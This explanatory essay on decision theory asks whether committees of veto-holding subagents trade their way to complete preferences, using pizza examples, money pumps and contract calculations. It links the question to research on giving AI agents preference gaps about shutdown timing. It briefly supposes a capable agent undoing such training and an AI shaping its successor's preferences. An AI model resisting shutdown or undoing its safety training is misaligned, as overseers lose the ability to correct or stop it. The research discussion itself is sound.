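# Whether Committees of Utility-Maximizing Subagents Trade Their Way to Complete Preferences

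## What is a committee with preference gaps, and what would it mean to complete them?

Decision theorists usually model an agent as ranking every possible outcome on a single scale and choosing the highest-ranked option. A committee is a system whose choices depend on several members, each with its own scale. If every member has a veto, the committee leaves its current state only when the change makes no member worse off. When members disagree about which of two outcomes is better, the committee as a whole does not rank those outcomes, and this is called a preference gap. Some researchers hold that a committee with gaps is a stable alternative to a single maximizer. Others expect its members to make deals with one another until they act as one maximizer with no gaps. The answer matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build preference gaps into artificial agents so that those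 agents have no reason to resist being shut down.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that preference gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory counts anyone who has them as irrational. Hill (2018) adds that they arise naturally in groups.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines preference, indifference and preference gaps using a single relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent when each is at least as preferred as the other, and it has a preference gap when neither is. Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive when, for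 any X at least as preferred as Y and Y at least as preferred as Z, X is also at least as preferred as Z.

These definitions alone leave indifference and preference gaps hard to tell apart. Gustafsson imagines replacing every indifference of a perfectly orthodox agent with a gap and changing nothing else. The new agent would be no easier to exploit, and for practical purposes it would be the same agent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses two cases to illustrate a test that separates the two. Someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, because they will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh bill. The same person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may well change nothing. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of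 the options is a preference gap. Philosophers call the small improvement a sweetening and its opposite a souring.

A utility function assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher number, and is indifferent exactly when the numbers are equal. Any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so an agent with a utility function has complete and transitive preferences.

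The standard theorem linking preferences to utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if some utility function over outcomes exists such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X and any third lottery Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. The axioms leave the zero and unit of the utility scale arbitrary, so a utility of 3 for one agent can't be compared with a utility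 of 3 for another. The theorem assumes completeness, and Thornley stresses that it contains no claim about bad trades or lost resources, so anyone who thinks that agents with preference gaps must lose out needs a further argument.

### The pizza committee

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, offer an example small enough to check by hand. David and John share one pizza and assign the toppings these utilities:

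| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A few times, say three, someone offers David and John a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they hold. If both prefer the new pizza, they take it; otherwise one of them vetoes the trade. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019), the earlier essay that introduced committees of this kind, used a slightly looser rule, under which a member approves any change that does not lower its utility. Neither David nor John assigns the same utility to two toppings, so the two rules give the same result here.

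Five toppings make ten pairs, and the committee ranks eight of them. Cheese loses to every other topping and sausage beats every other topping, which settles seven pairs. Pepperoni beats mushroom because it gives John and David one more point each. The two unranked pairs both involve anchovy. If the committee moves from mushroom to anchovy, David gains two points and John loses one, so John vetoes the move, and David vetoes the reverse. If it moves from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains two points and David loses one, so David vetoes the move, and John vetoes the reverse.

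No single utility function reproduces this pattern. Such a function would have to assign pepperoni a higher number than mushroom, so anchovy's number would differ from at least one of theirs, and that difference would represent a preference the committee does not have. Treating "no preference" as a tie fails for the same reason. If anchovy tied with both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would have to tie with each other, but both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

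The sweetening test gives the same result. The committee has no preference between mushroom and anchovy. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, so its lack of preference between mushroom and anchovy is a gap. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The definition needs the third option because a utility function could represent a lone pair of unranked options by assigning both the same number.

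Completing the committee's preferences means filling the gaps while keeping the eight rankings it already has. In this example, that means deciding where anchovy goes, and there are three options if we leave ties aside. Placing it below mushroom gives John's own ranking, and placing it above pepperoni gives David's. Placing it between the two gives a ranking that neither of them holds, in which John accepts swapping mushroom for anchovy and David accepts swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Anchovy could also tie with mushroom or with pepperoni, which makes five completions in all. The contract that Wentworth and Lorell propose is meant to produce the middle ranking, and a later section explains its terms. The change from a committee with gaps to a system that acts on one complete ranking is a merger, whichever completion the members choose.

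An observer may also mistake a completion for a ranking the agent had all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies gaps by whether they can be resolved in exactly one way, in several, or in none. A gap with exactly one resolution typically comes from ignorance or lack of reflection, and the agent has a complete ranking but hasn't found it yet. A gap with no resolution remains however long the agent reflects, as when someone cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Wentworth (2019) warns against reading every gap as a hidden ranking. One can always pick a completion and use it as a "weak" utility function, which is right wherever the agent has a preference. But for a committee, this invents an opinion about anchovy that no further observation would confirm, when the committee actually has a disposition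 to stay where it is.

### Two readings of "no preference"

That disposition is one of two different things that writers in this dispute mean by a lack of preference. It goes back at least to the economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), a theory of choice under uncertainty that replaces completeness with an inertia assumption, under which the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Wentworth's committee behaves the same way, keeping its mushroom pizza when someone offers anchovy.

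In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley instead defines preference as reliable choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. The sweetening test still separates indifference from a gap. An agent with a gap between careers as an accountant and as a clown sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and a slightly higher salary for the clown does not make its choice reliable.

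The choice of reading changes what an agent ends up with. Suppose an agent with the committee's preferences holds a pepperoni pizza and receives only two offers, first to swap it for anchovy and then, if it accepts, to swap anchovy for mushroom. An agent that keeps what it has at each gap stays with pepperoni. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each gap ends up with mushroom a quarter of the time, which is worse than what it started with. If the trades run the other way, from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, the first agent stays with mushroom, while the coin-tosser reaches pepperoni a quarter of the time. Keeping what it has therefore protects an agent from a run of bad trades but makes it miss some good ones, while an agent that only tosses coins can do badly in both ways. Thornley's remedy is a further rule that the agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already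 turned down. The dispute over whether gaps leave an agent worse off depends largely on which rules of this kind it can follow.

Inertia also needs a status quo, so it gives no guidance to an agent that must choose between two things it does not yet hold. Experimenters can also measure random choice. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, score an agent's lack of preference by the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly they are spread over the available options. An agent that always chose the same option out of inertia would score zero, just like an agent with a firm preference.

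### A description or a set of parts

Wentworth's 2019 essay includes the general result that any consistent preferences over finitely many options, even with gaps, match those of some committee that requires unanimity. "Consistent" here means free of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each option can be placed at a point in a space with one dimension per member, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B lies higher along every dimension. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of dimensions that makes this possible. For the pizza example it is two, because the table above shows that two are enough, and one would amount to a single utility function, which could not produce the gap.

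The result describes behaviour and leaves open what produces it. A single diner who cares about flavour and health, but has no rate at which to trade one for the other, could make exactly the ten comparisons that David and John make. So could an agent whose gaps come from missing information or too little computing power. The committee model correctly describes how all of these agents behave, even though none of them contains a committee. A financial market, by contrast, does consist of separate traders who have their own holdings and can refuse a deal. When discussing people, Wentworth goes beyond behaviour to a claim about internal structure, and would bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several separate optimizers negotiating with one another, rather than one.

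The distinction matters for mergers because real members such as David and John can sign a contract, which two dimensions in a diagram cannot do. A proof that real members would merge therefore does not carry over to every agent that can be described as a committee. Wentworth and Lorell partly answer this by suggesting that something outside the agent, such as a designer, natural selection or a training process, might settle the agent's preferences in advance and fill the gaps because doing so is advantageous. For AI systems, that is a claim about training and needs separate evidence.

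### How the dispute arose

Wentworth set out the original position in *Why Subagents?* (2019), arguing that committees cannot lose resources to a series of bad trades, and that theorists could therefore use them in most places where they would otherwise assume a utility maximizer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in conversation and published a reconstruction of the exchange in March 2023, *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The character who speaks for Soares grants that a system can be safe from bad trades and still lack a utility function, but argues that competent members would find a side deal rather than keep passing up sure gains. Wentworth told Soares that the dialogue did not misrepresent him in any important way.

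By then the conversation was more than a year old, and neither of them had taken it further. Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest revived it by proposing preference gaps as a way around the problem of shutting down advanced AI. In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth says the 2019 argument was wrong and credits Soares with the correction. Thornley replied that the new argument covers only one way of choosing, in which subagents can veto each offer as it comes without considering later ones. In August, Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) provided theorems that support Thornley's position. Petersen's agents plan ahead and refuse any plan that is strictly worse than another they could have followed. Under stated conditions, they neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains, and some of their preference gaps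 remain however many choices they face.

Thornley's proposal gives an agent a gap between any two courses of events in which its shutdown comes after different lengths of time, and ordinary preferences between courses of the same length. No improvement to one of the courses turns such a gap into a preference, so the agent should never give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves a version of this from the gaps and some further conditions. Cullen and colleagues have since applied the idea to Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. On their test questions, the model gave the longer course an average probability of 0.995 before training and 0.487, close to an even split, afterward. If committees do trade their way to complete preferences, a more capable agent might have reason to undo this kind of training. Wentworth and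 Lorell concluded from their own argument that designers either cannot rely on gaps for safety or must find a way around the argument.

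## What can outsiders take from a unanimous committee, and what does it pass up?

Wentworth's 2019 case for committees rests on a short proof. Under the veto rule, any member who would lose from a trade blocks it, so each accepted trade leaves every member's utility equal or higher. After any chain of trades, every member is at least as well off as at the start, so an outsider can't lead the committee to a state that even one member ranks below its starting state.

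Unanimity also rules out the classic swindle of leading an agent through a circle of trades and charging it along the way. The committee would end in its original state minus a fee. Any member who cares about the fee would have vetoed whichever trade caused the loss. If no member cares about the fee, the committee has not lost anything it values.

Theorists usually test agents with gaps on the single-souring pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent holds A, prefers A to a slightly worse version A⁻, and has a gap between B and either of them. An outsider offers B in exchange for A, then A⁻ in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but an agent that makes both ends up with a worse version of what it had. For David and John, A can be pepperoni, B anchovy and A⁻ mushroom. The first swap would lower John's utility from 3 to 1, so he blocks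 it and the pump never starts. If the committee had started with anchovy, David would have blocked the second swap, which would lower his utility from 3 to 1. When there is a gap between two options, a move in either direction makes some member worse off, so no series of offers can get the committee from one to the other.

Majority voting gives no such protection, as the philosopher Adam Bales points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Suppose one director of a company ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A board that holds X and decides by majority will pay a little to swap X for Z, a little more to swap Z for Y, and more again to get X back. If the same board required unanimity, it would refuse all these swaps and keep whatever it started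 with, so outsiders couldn't drain its money but couldn't trade with it either.

The proof requires that members' utilities stay the same throughout and that the committee hold something to begin with. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a dual-souring pump in which the agent first picks one of two menus, one offering A⁻ or B and the other A or B⁻, where A⁻ and B⁻ are worse versions of A and B. It may then choose A⁻ from the first menu, though the second offered A, or B⁻ from the second, though the first offered B. A committee that holds none of these options has no status quo to protect it from this pump.

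Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem. If all members agree on the probabilities, the proof carries over to expected utility, although bad luck can still leave a member worse off. If members disagree about the probabilities and keep separate purses, they can accept trades that guarantee a combined loss. Suppose David is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and John is 90% sure that it won't. A bookmaker sells each of them, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if his own forecast comes true. Both expect to gain a dollar and neither minds the other's ticket, so neither uses the veto. The bookmaker collects $16 and pays out $10 whatever the weather. Each trade improved the members' prospects by their own estimates, as the proof requires, but together they are certain to lose $6.

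### Which agents behave like a committee

The proof matters more because many agents with gaps behave like committees. By the general result in *Why Subagents?*, some committee matches any cycle-free preferences over finitely many options. The construction starts with an arrow from each option to every option that the agent prefers to it. Because there are no cycles, one can list the options so that every arrow points forward (a topological sort), and an option's place in the list can serve as its utility. The list is a completion, so it adds a ranking wherever the agent has a gap.

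A second list can cancel the invented preference. For a gap between X and Y, adding an arrow from X to Y and sorting gives one list, and replacing it with an arrow from Y to X and sorting again gives another. Neither arrow can create a cycle, because that would require an existing path of arrows between X and Y, and the agent would then already have a preference between them. One list places Y higher and the other places X higher, so two members with these lists as their utilities veto each other's moves across the gap. Repeating this for every gap produces a committee that approves exactly the changes the agent prefers. This method uses two members per gap, which is usually far more than necessary. The smallest number that works is the order dimension.

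Wentworth's original example has four pizzas: cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese and prefers both toppings to one, but has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom. Sorting twice gives these utilities:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni lover | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom lover | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

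The two members agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on the last, which is the gap. Wentworth describes them more simply, with one caring only about whether there is pepperoni and the other only about whether there are mushrooms. That description works only under the looser veto rule of his 2019 essay. The mushroom member gains nothing from trading plain cheese for pepperoni, so a committee that required every member to gain would refuse the trade and keep the cheese.

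If we add olives, the agent needs a third member. Suppose it prefers one of the eight possible pizzas to another exactly when the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more. The agent has a gap between pepperoni alone and mushroom with olive, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. By the same reasoning, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olive, and some member must rank olive alone above pepperoni with mushroom. No member can hold two of these opinions. For example, someone who held the first two would rank pepperoni above mushroom with olive, mushroom with olive above mushroom alone, mushroom alone above pepperoni with olive, and pepperoni with olive above pepperoni alone, and so would rank pepperoni above itself. The committee therefore needs at least three members, and with infinitely many options it may need infinitely many.

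Economists proved a counterpart for lotteries well before Wentworth wrote. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. His example was someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed, and will not name the exact point at which the preference flips. Aumann showed that even without completeness, there is a utility function that always gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility. But that function also ranks lotteries between which the agent has no preference, and several functions meet the same condition.

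Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single utility function with a set of them. An agent that satisfies the other standard axioms regards one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The theorem covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones. Aumann's cocoa drinker can be modelled as a committee of two. Both members assign utility 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. The expected utility of a lottery between coffee and tea is then the chance of tea. Both members prefer cocoa when that chance is below 40%, both prefer the lottery when it is above 60%, and they disagree in between.

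Adding a member who gives cocoa 0.5 would change none of the committee's choices, since that member agrees whenever the other two do. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set of utilities is unique only in a sense that allows for such additions. From the cocoa drinker's choices, an observer could infer the range from 0.4 to 0.6 but not the number of members. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* proves that, in more abstract settings, a standard continuity condition guarantees such a set of utilities when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

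### Staying put as an ordinary habit

People often hold on to what they already have, and behavioural economists usually explain this by supposing that preferences change with possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as a set of different agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision has made the person better or worse off. Fixed but incomplete preferences would explain the same behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025), by a group of psychologists, extends this kind of explanation to other well-known anomalies, including the tendency to keep putting money into a failing project because of what has already been spent.

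A unanimous committee's choices can look irrational. An observer would see the David and John committee keep mushroom when offered anchovy, keep anchovy when offered pepperoni, and yet give up mushroom for pepperoni. Someone who reads every refusal as "at least as good" would conclude that mushroom is at least as good as anchovy and anchovy at least as good as pepperoni, while mushroom is worse than pepperoni. This violates transitivity, which normally exposes an agent to a money pump. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) defends such choices as rational because an agent that sticks to its status quo never moves to something it ranks lower. The committee's actual preferences are transitive, and the intransitivity comes from how the observer reads the refusals.

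### The gain behind a veto

The same habit is costly when the trades run the other way. In the single-sweetening pump the agent holds A and receives an offer of B, then an offer to exchange B for A⁺, a slightly better version of A. For David and John, A is mushroom, B is anchovy and A⁺ is pepperoni, and the committee keeps its mushroom pizza because John blocks the first trade. Setting the two chains side by side shows why the rule can't block one and allow the other:

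| Chain of offers | David's change at each step | John's change at each step | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni to anchovy to mushroom | +1, then −2 | −2, then +1 | −1 |
| Mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni | +2, then −1 | −1, then +2 | +1 |

In both chains David gains and then loses, while John loses and then gains. The veto rule depends only on whether a member loses at the current step, so it stops both chains at the same place. To tell them apart, the committee would have to consider where each chain ends.

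Wentworth's favourite real example of a committee is a financial market, which makes this drawback harder to dismiss as a quirk of the pizza example. Economists have long known that a market need not behave as if it had a utility function over the goods it holds. The distribution of wealth among traders acts as a hidden variable that depends on how the market reached its current prices.

Soares's dialogue illustrates this with two traders. Alice's utility is twice the logarithm of her peppers plus the logarithm of her mushrooms, up to scale, and Bob's has the weights reversed. Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and someone offers it 10 peppers in exchange for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, her utility rises by about 0.085 and the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, his utility falls by about 0.115 and the market refuses. (The dialogue uses larger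 quantities and swaps the two traders' equilibrium holdings in its arithmetic, but its conclusion still holds.) An outsider who saw only the totals would see the same market accept the offer in one case and refuse it in the other. Here the two cases start from different distributions of wealth, but Wentworth told Soares that with other kinds of utilities the difference need not come from unequal starting wealth.

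*Why Subagents?* models such path dependence by splitting a state according to how it was reached. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. New York then becomes two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between the two, and so has no preference between them. Likewise, traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so the market has a gap in its preferences between any two distributions.

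Soares's reply makes use of much the same idea. Nobody, he says, claimed that a group of traders must have preferences over total quantities of goods. The group may instead have preferences over who holds what, and "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 25,000 peppers" are then simply different outcomes. The apparent path dependence comes from describing the outcomes too coarsely. This removes the puzzle about totals, but the gaps remain, and Wentworth's character responds with a pair of trades that a market would refuse even when every outcome specifies who holds what:

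| Step | Alice's peppers | Bob's mushrooms | Bob's peppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Second trade | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Alice gives Bob a pepper | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both and Alice then handed over one pepper, each would be a pepper ahead. This is the sweetening pump with the members' holdings written out. The state after the first trade corresponds to B, and the state at the bottom of the table to A⁺.

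Wentworth's character presents these vetoes as proof that a group of agents need not act like an agent. Soares replies that traders who value peppers would create a side channel for the transfer if they did not already have one. Even without the transfer, the two trades together give Alice two peppers and leave Bob no worse off, so a committee that followed Wentworth's looser rule would approve them as a single package. The committee misses this gain because it votes on each trade separately.

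The dispute thus involves two standards. The weaker requires that an agent cannot be drained, and the committee meets it. The stronger also requires that the agent not pass up sure gains, and it is the one that connects trading behaviour to a utility function. Soares's dialogue illustrates the stronger standard with single goods. Suppose an agent refuses to give up a mushroom for a pepper. It should then be willing to give up a pepper for two mushrooms, because accepting both trades would leave it one mushroom richer than refusing both.

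A committee that votes on each offer as it comes can't meet the stronger standard while it has gaps. Any gap between two options, A and B, persists when one of them, say A, is slightly improved to A+. Suppose the committee holds A and is offered B, and would then be offered A+ in exchange for B. It vetoes the first trade and keeps A, though accepting both trades would have given it A+. Other ways of choosing may avoid this.

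Soares's traders also need to know roughly which offers are coming and to be able to hold each other to an agreement. The veto rule provides neither, though a contract is meant to provide the second. If Alice accepts the first trade and the second offer never arrives, she has lost a pepper. If it does arrive, Bob already has his two extra mushrooms and gains by vetoing it. Wentworth's character points out that many real systems can do neither of these things. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't start trading energy on the side just because both would gain from it. Soares agrees that many existing optimizing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. His claim is about much more capable systems, and neither writer offers evidence about where a given AI system would fall between a pancreas and an ideal trader.

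### Whether gaps expose an agent to losses after all

Gustafsson rejects the protective half too, arguing that a rational agent with gaps would pay for something it could have kept for free. The single-souring pump does not show this, because it is non-forcing, meaning that the agent can refuse a trade at some step without acting irrationally. So *Money-Pump Arguments* introduces the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds A. It prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻ to A⁻⁻, prefers B to B⁻, and has a gap wherever the argument compares a version of A with a version of B. It knows all the offers in advance:

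| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with A⁻ | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Ends with A⁻⁻ | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Ends with B | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Ends with B⁻ | Keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 it has a gap between A and B⁻, so it might choose either. Declining offer 3 could lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, but not to anything it prefers to B, so it would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, where it also has a gap and might choose either. Declining offer 1 could lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, but not to anything it prefers to A⁻. So it accepts offer 1 and ends up with A⁻, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

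This reasoning depends on several premises. If a gap between two options survives a slight worsening of one, it must also survive some slight worsening of the other; otherwise the agent lacks some of the preferences the pump requires. The agent must plan ahead and trust itself to choose rationally later, at least at any point it can reach without making a mistake. And if certain preferences would make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even in a situation that is only possible, those preferences must be irrational. Gustafsson does not claim that such situations are likely.

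The most contested premise is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson uses it to justify the caution at offers 1 and 3. If an agent swaps A for B and then B for A⁻, the sequence is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. By separability, it can't be the second, because A is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A⁻. So the first choice must be irrational. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first choice is irrational even if the agent would have kept B. A rational agent therefore never risks ending up with a worse version of something it can have now when it has nothing to gain.

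All members of David and John's kind of committee prefer A to A⁻ and to A⁻⁻, so in this tree the committee would decline the first two offers. It would also decline the last two and keep A, because some member loses by moving from A to B or to B⁻. Gustafsson holds that even agents who know in advance how they will break ties must be cautious, because the argument for caution assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. By that standard, the committee is irrational to decline offer 1. But declining doesn't leave the committee worse off, and an outsider who set up the four offers would gain nothing from it.

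Thornley's reply is more general. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximize expected utility can end up with a worse outcome than it could have had. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences but, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, contains nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It shows that the policies no other policy beats across all circumstances are those that maximize expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

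Gustafsson's arguments conclude that preferential gaps are irrational, but they are not theorems, and they depend on premises that an artificial agent might not satisfy. Thornley rejects separability because it conflicts with the rule against choosing something worse than an option already turned down. Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes it when arguing for transitivity, and Thornley notes that the arguments for independence and continuity assume it too.

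Gustafsson objected to Thornley's rule in an online exchange, arguing that an agent holding B, with A gone, has no reason at that point to rule out A⁻, because none of its remaining options is better than A⁻. This objection doesn't depend on whether agents can remember what they turned down. Thornley defends the rule on the grounds that following it never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The two are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and an agent that follows a rule for no present reason may well fail to meet that standard. For an AI system the question is what it will do, and training could instil such a rule whether or not the system has a reason to follow it at each step.

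Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument requires that a money pump exists for each of the four axioms and that advanced AI will avoid being pumped. To be useful in practice, it also requires that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility helps to predict what it will do. Bales denies all three claims. No one has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will always pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, however small its probability, but such an agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. And since a suitable choice of utilities can represent any behaviour as maximizing expected utility, knowing only that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't help to predict its behaviour.

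Bales assesses whether AI will avoid money pumps by weighing the advantages of avoiding them against the disadvantages. Companies and democracies survive fierce competition even though majority voting leaves them open to pumps, presumably because the pumps seldom matter in practice or because voting has other advantages. A pump that nobody sets up does no harm, and people who want to take advantage of an AI system could use fraud or force whatever the structure of its preferences. Training an agent to satisfy the axioms also takes effort that could have improved it in other ways. Exact maximization of expected utility is computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI system that helps to train its successor may prefer not to bring the successor's preferences into line with the axioms. If a system has cyclic preferences, a successor without the cycle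 will sometimes pay for an outcome that the original system would have paid to avoid.

Bales concludes that training will probably push advanced AI towards preferences that are harder to exploit, especially in situations it often faces, but won't make it fully immune. Bales is less sympathetic to Thornley on completeness, and suspects in a footnote, without spelling out why, that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

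Most of this weighing concerns losses to an adversary, which a committee with a veto rule already avoids. But a committee can miss gains without an adversary. Alice and Bob can meet two complementary offers in ordinary trade, and each time they refuse both, they end up poorer than if they had accepted both. So Bales's point that purely hypothetical pumps do no harm is less reassuring for a committee that passes up gains, at least where such pairs of offers are common. The argument about successors, however, seems to carry over to gaps. If a committee has a gap between A and B, a successor that prefers A will sometimes pay to exchange B for A, so the members who favour B have good reason to veto building it.

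## How does a contract turn the committee into one maximizer?

A committee that votes on each offer separately can miss gains its members could get by agreeing on a plan beforehand. Soares gives an extreme case in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers, each with probability one half. One would give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1, and the other would do the reverse. They can't pay each other. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose the dollar blocks the offer, and neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. One of them will still lose a dollar, so they must make the agreement before they know who that is, and then keep it.

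Wentworth and Lorell apply this idea to committees with preference gaps in *Why Not Subagents?*. They present the argument as a sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

### An exchange of vetoes

In the pizza example, each offer lets David and John swap the pizza they hold for a randomly chosen one. Before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now ranks all five toppings, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage.

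If the two moves happen equally often on average, the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often, and pepperoni more often. Both members prefer this.

However, the two moves may not be equally common. If offers of pepperoni are much more frequent than offers of anchovy, David will often give up anchovy and seldom get it in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When David and John sign, one random draw determines whether John gives up his veto, and another determines whether David gives up his. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto makes anchovy more likely in the end, and raising David's makes it less likely. The members choose the two probabilities so that the chance of anchovy stays the same.

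Because the members draw only once, the committee has fixed preferences from then on. If they drew again at every offer, the committee might accept a swap on one occasion and refuse it on the next, and no fixed ranking would describe that behaviour.

### A contract in numbers

Wentworth and Lorell give no figures, but the rules are simple enough to calculate them. Suppose the committee starts with cheese and receives three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. There are 125 equally likely sequences of offers, so one can count how many lead to each result under the veto rule:

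- The committee keeps cheese only if all three offers are cheese, which is 1 sequence.
- It gets sausage whenever sausage appears at all, which is 61 sequences.
- It ends with anchovy if anchovy is the first topping other than cheese and no sausage follows, which is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 sequences.
- It ends with mushroom if mushroom is the first topping other than cheese and neither pepperoni nor sausage follows, which is 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 sequences.
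- The remaining 29 sequences end with pepperoni.

The same kind of counting works for each version of the contract:

| Final topping | Veto rule | Both give up their vetoes | Only John gives up his | John always, David with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Anchovy | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.224 | 0.168 |
| Pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.296 | 0.224 | 0.280 |
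| Sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.128 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 2.960 | 3.072 |

If both members always give up their vetoes, the probability of anchovy falls slightly below its original 0.168. If only John gives up his, it rises above 0.168 and John ends up worse off. The contract therefore has both give up their vetoes with probability 7/9 and only John with probability 2/9. This keeps anchovy at 0.168 and moves a probability of 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni. Each member values pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so each gains 0.048 points on average.

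With these numbers, both members would gain even without the randomization, though John would gain more than David. Randomizing makes the contract good for both members however strong their preferences are. Suppose David barely preferred pepperoni to mushroom, with utilities of 1.1 and 1. If both members gave up their vetoes for certain, David's expected utility would fall by about 0.026. With the 7/9 draw, it would still rise by about 0.005. The balanced contract requires only that both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, with no comparison between one member's utilities and the other's.

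This gain is entirely in averages, since the contract doesn't make any single evening better for both members. In this setting, the veto rule never leaves the committee with a topping that both members rank below one they turned down. Every swap the committee accepts is an improvement for both members, so if both preferred a rejected topping to their final one, they would also have preferred it to the one they held when it was offered, and they would have accepted it.

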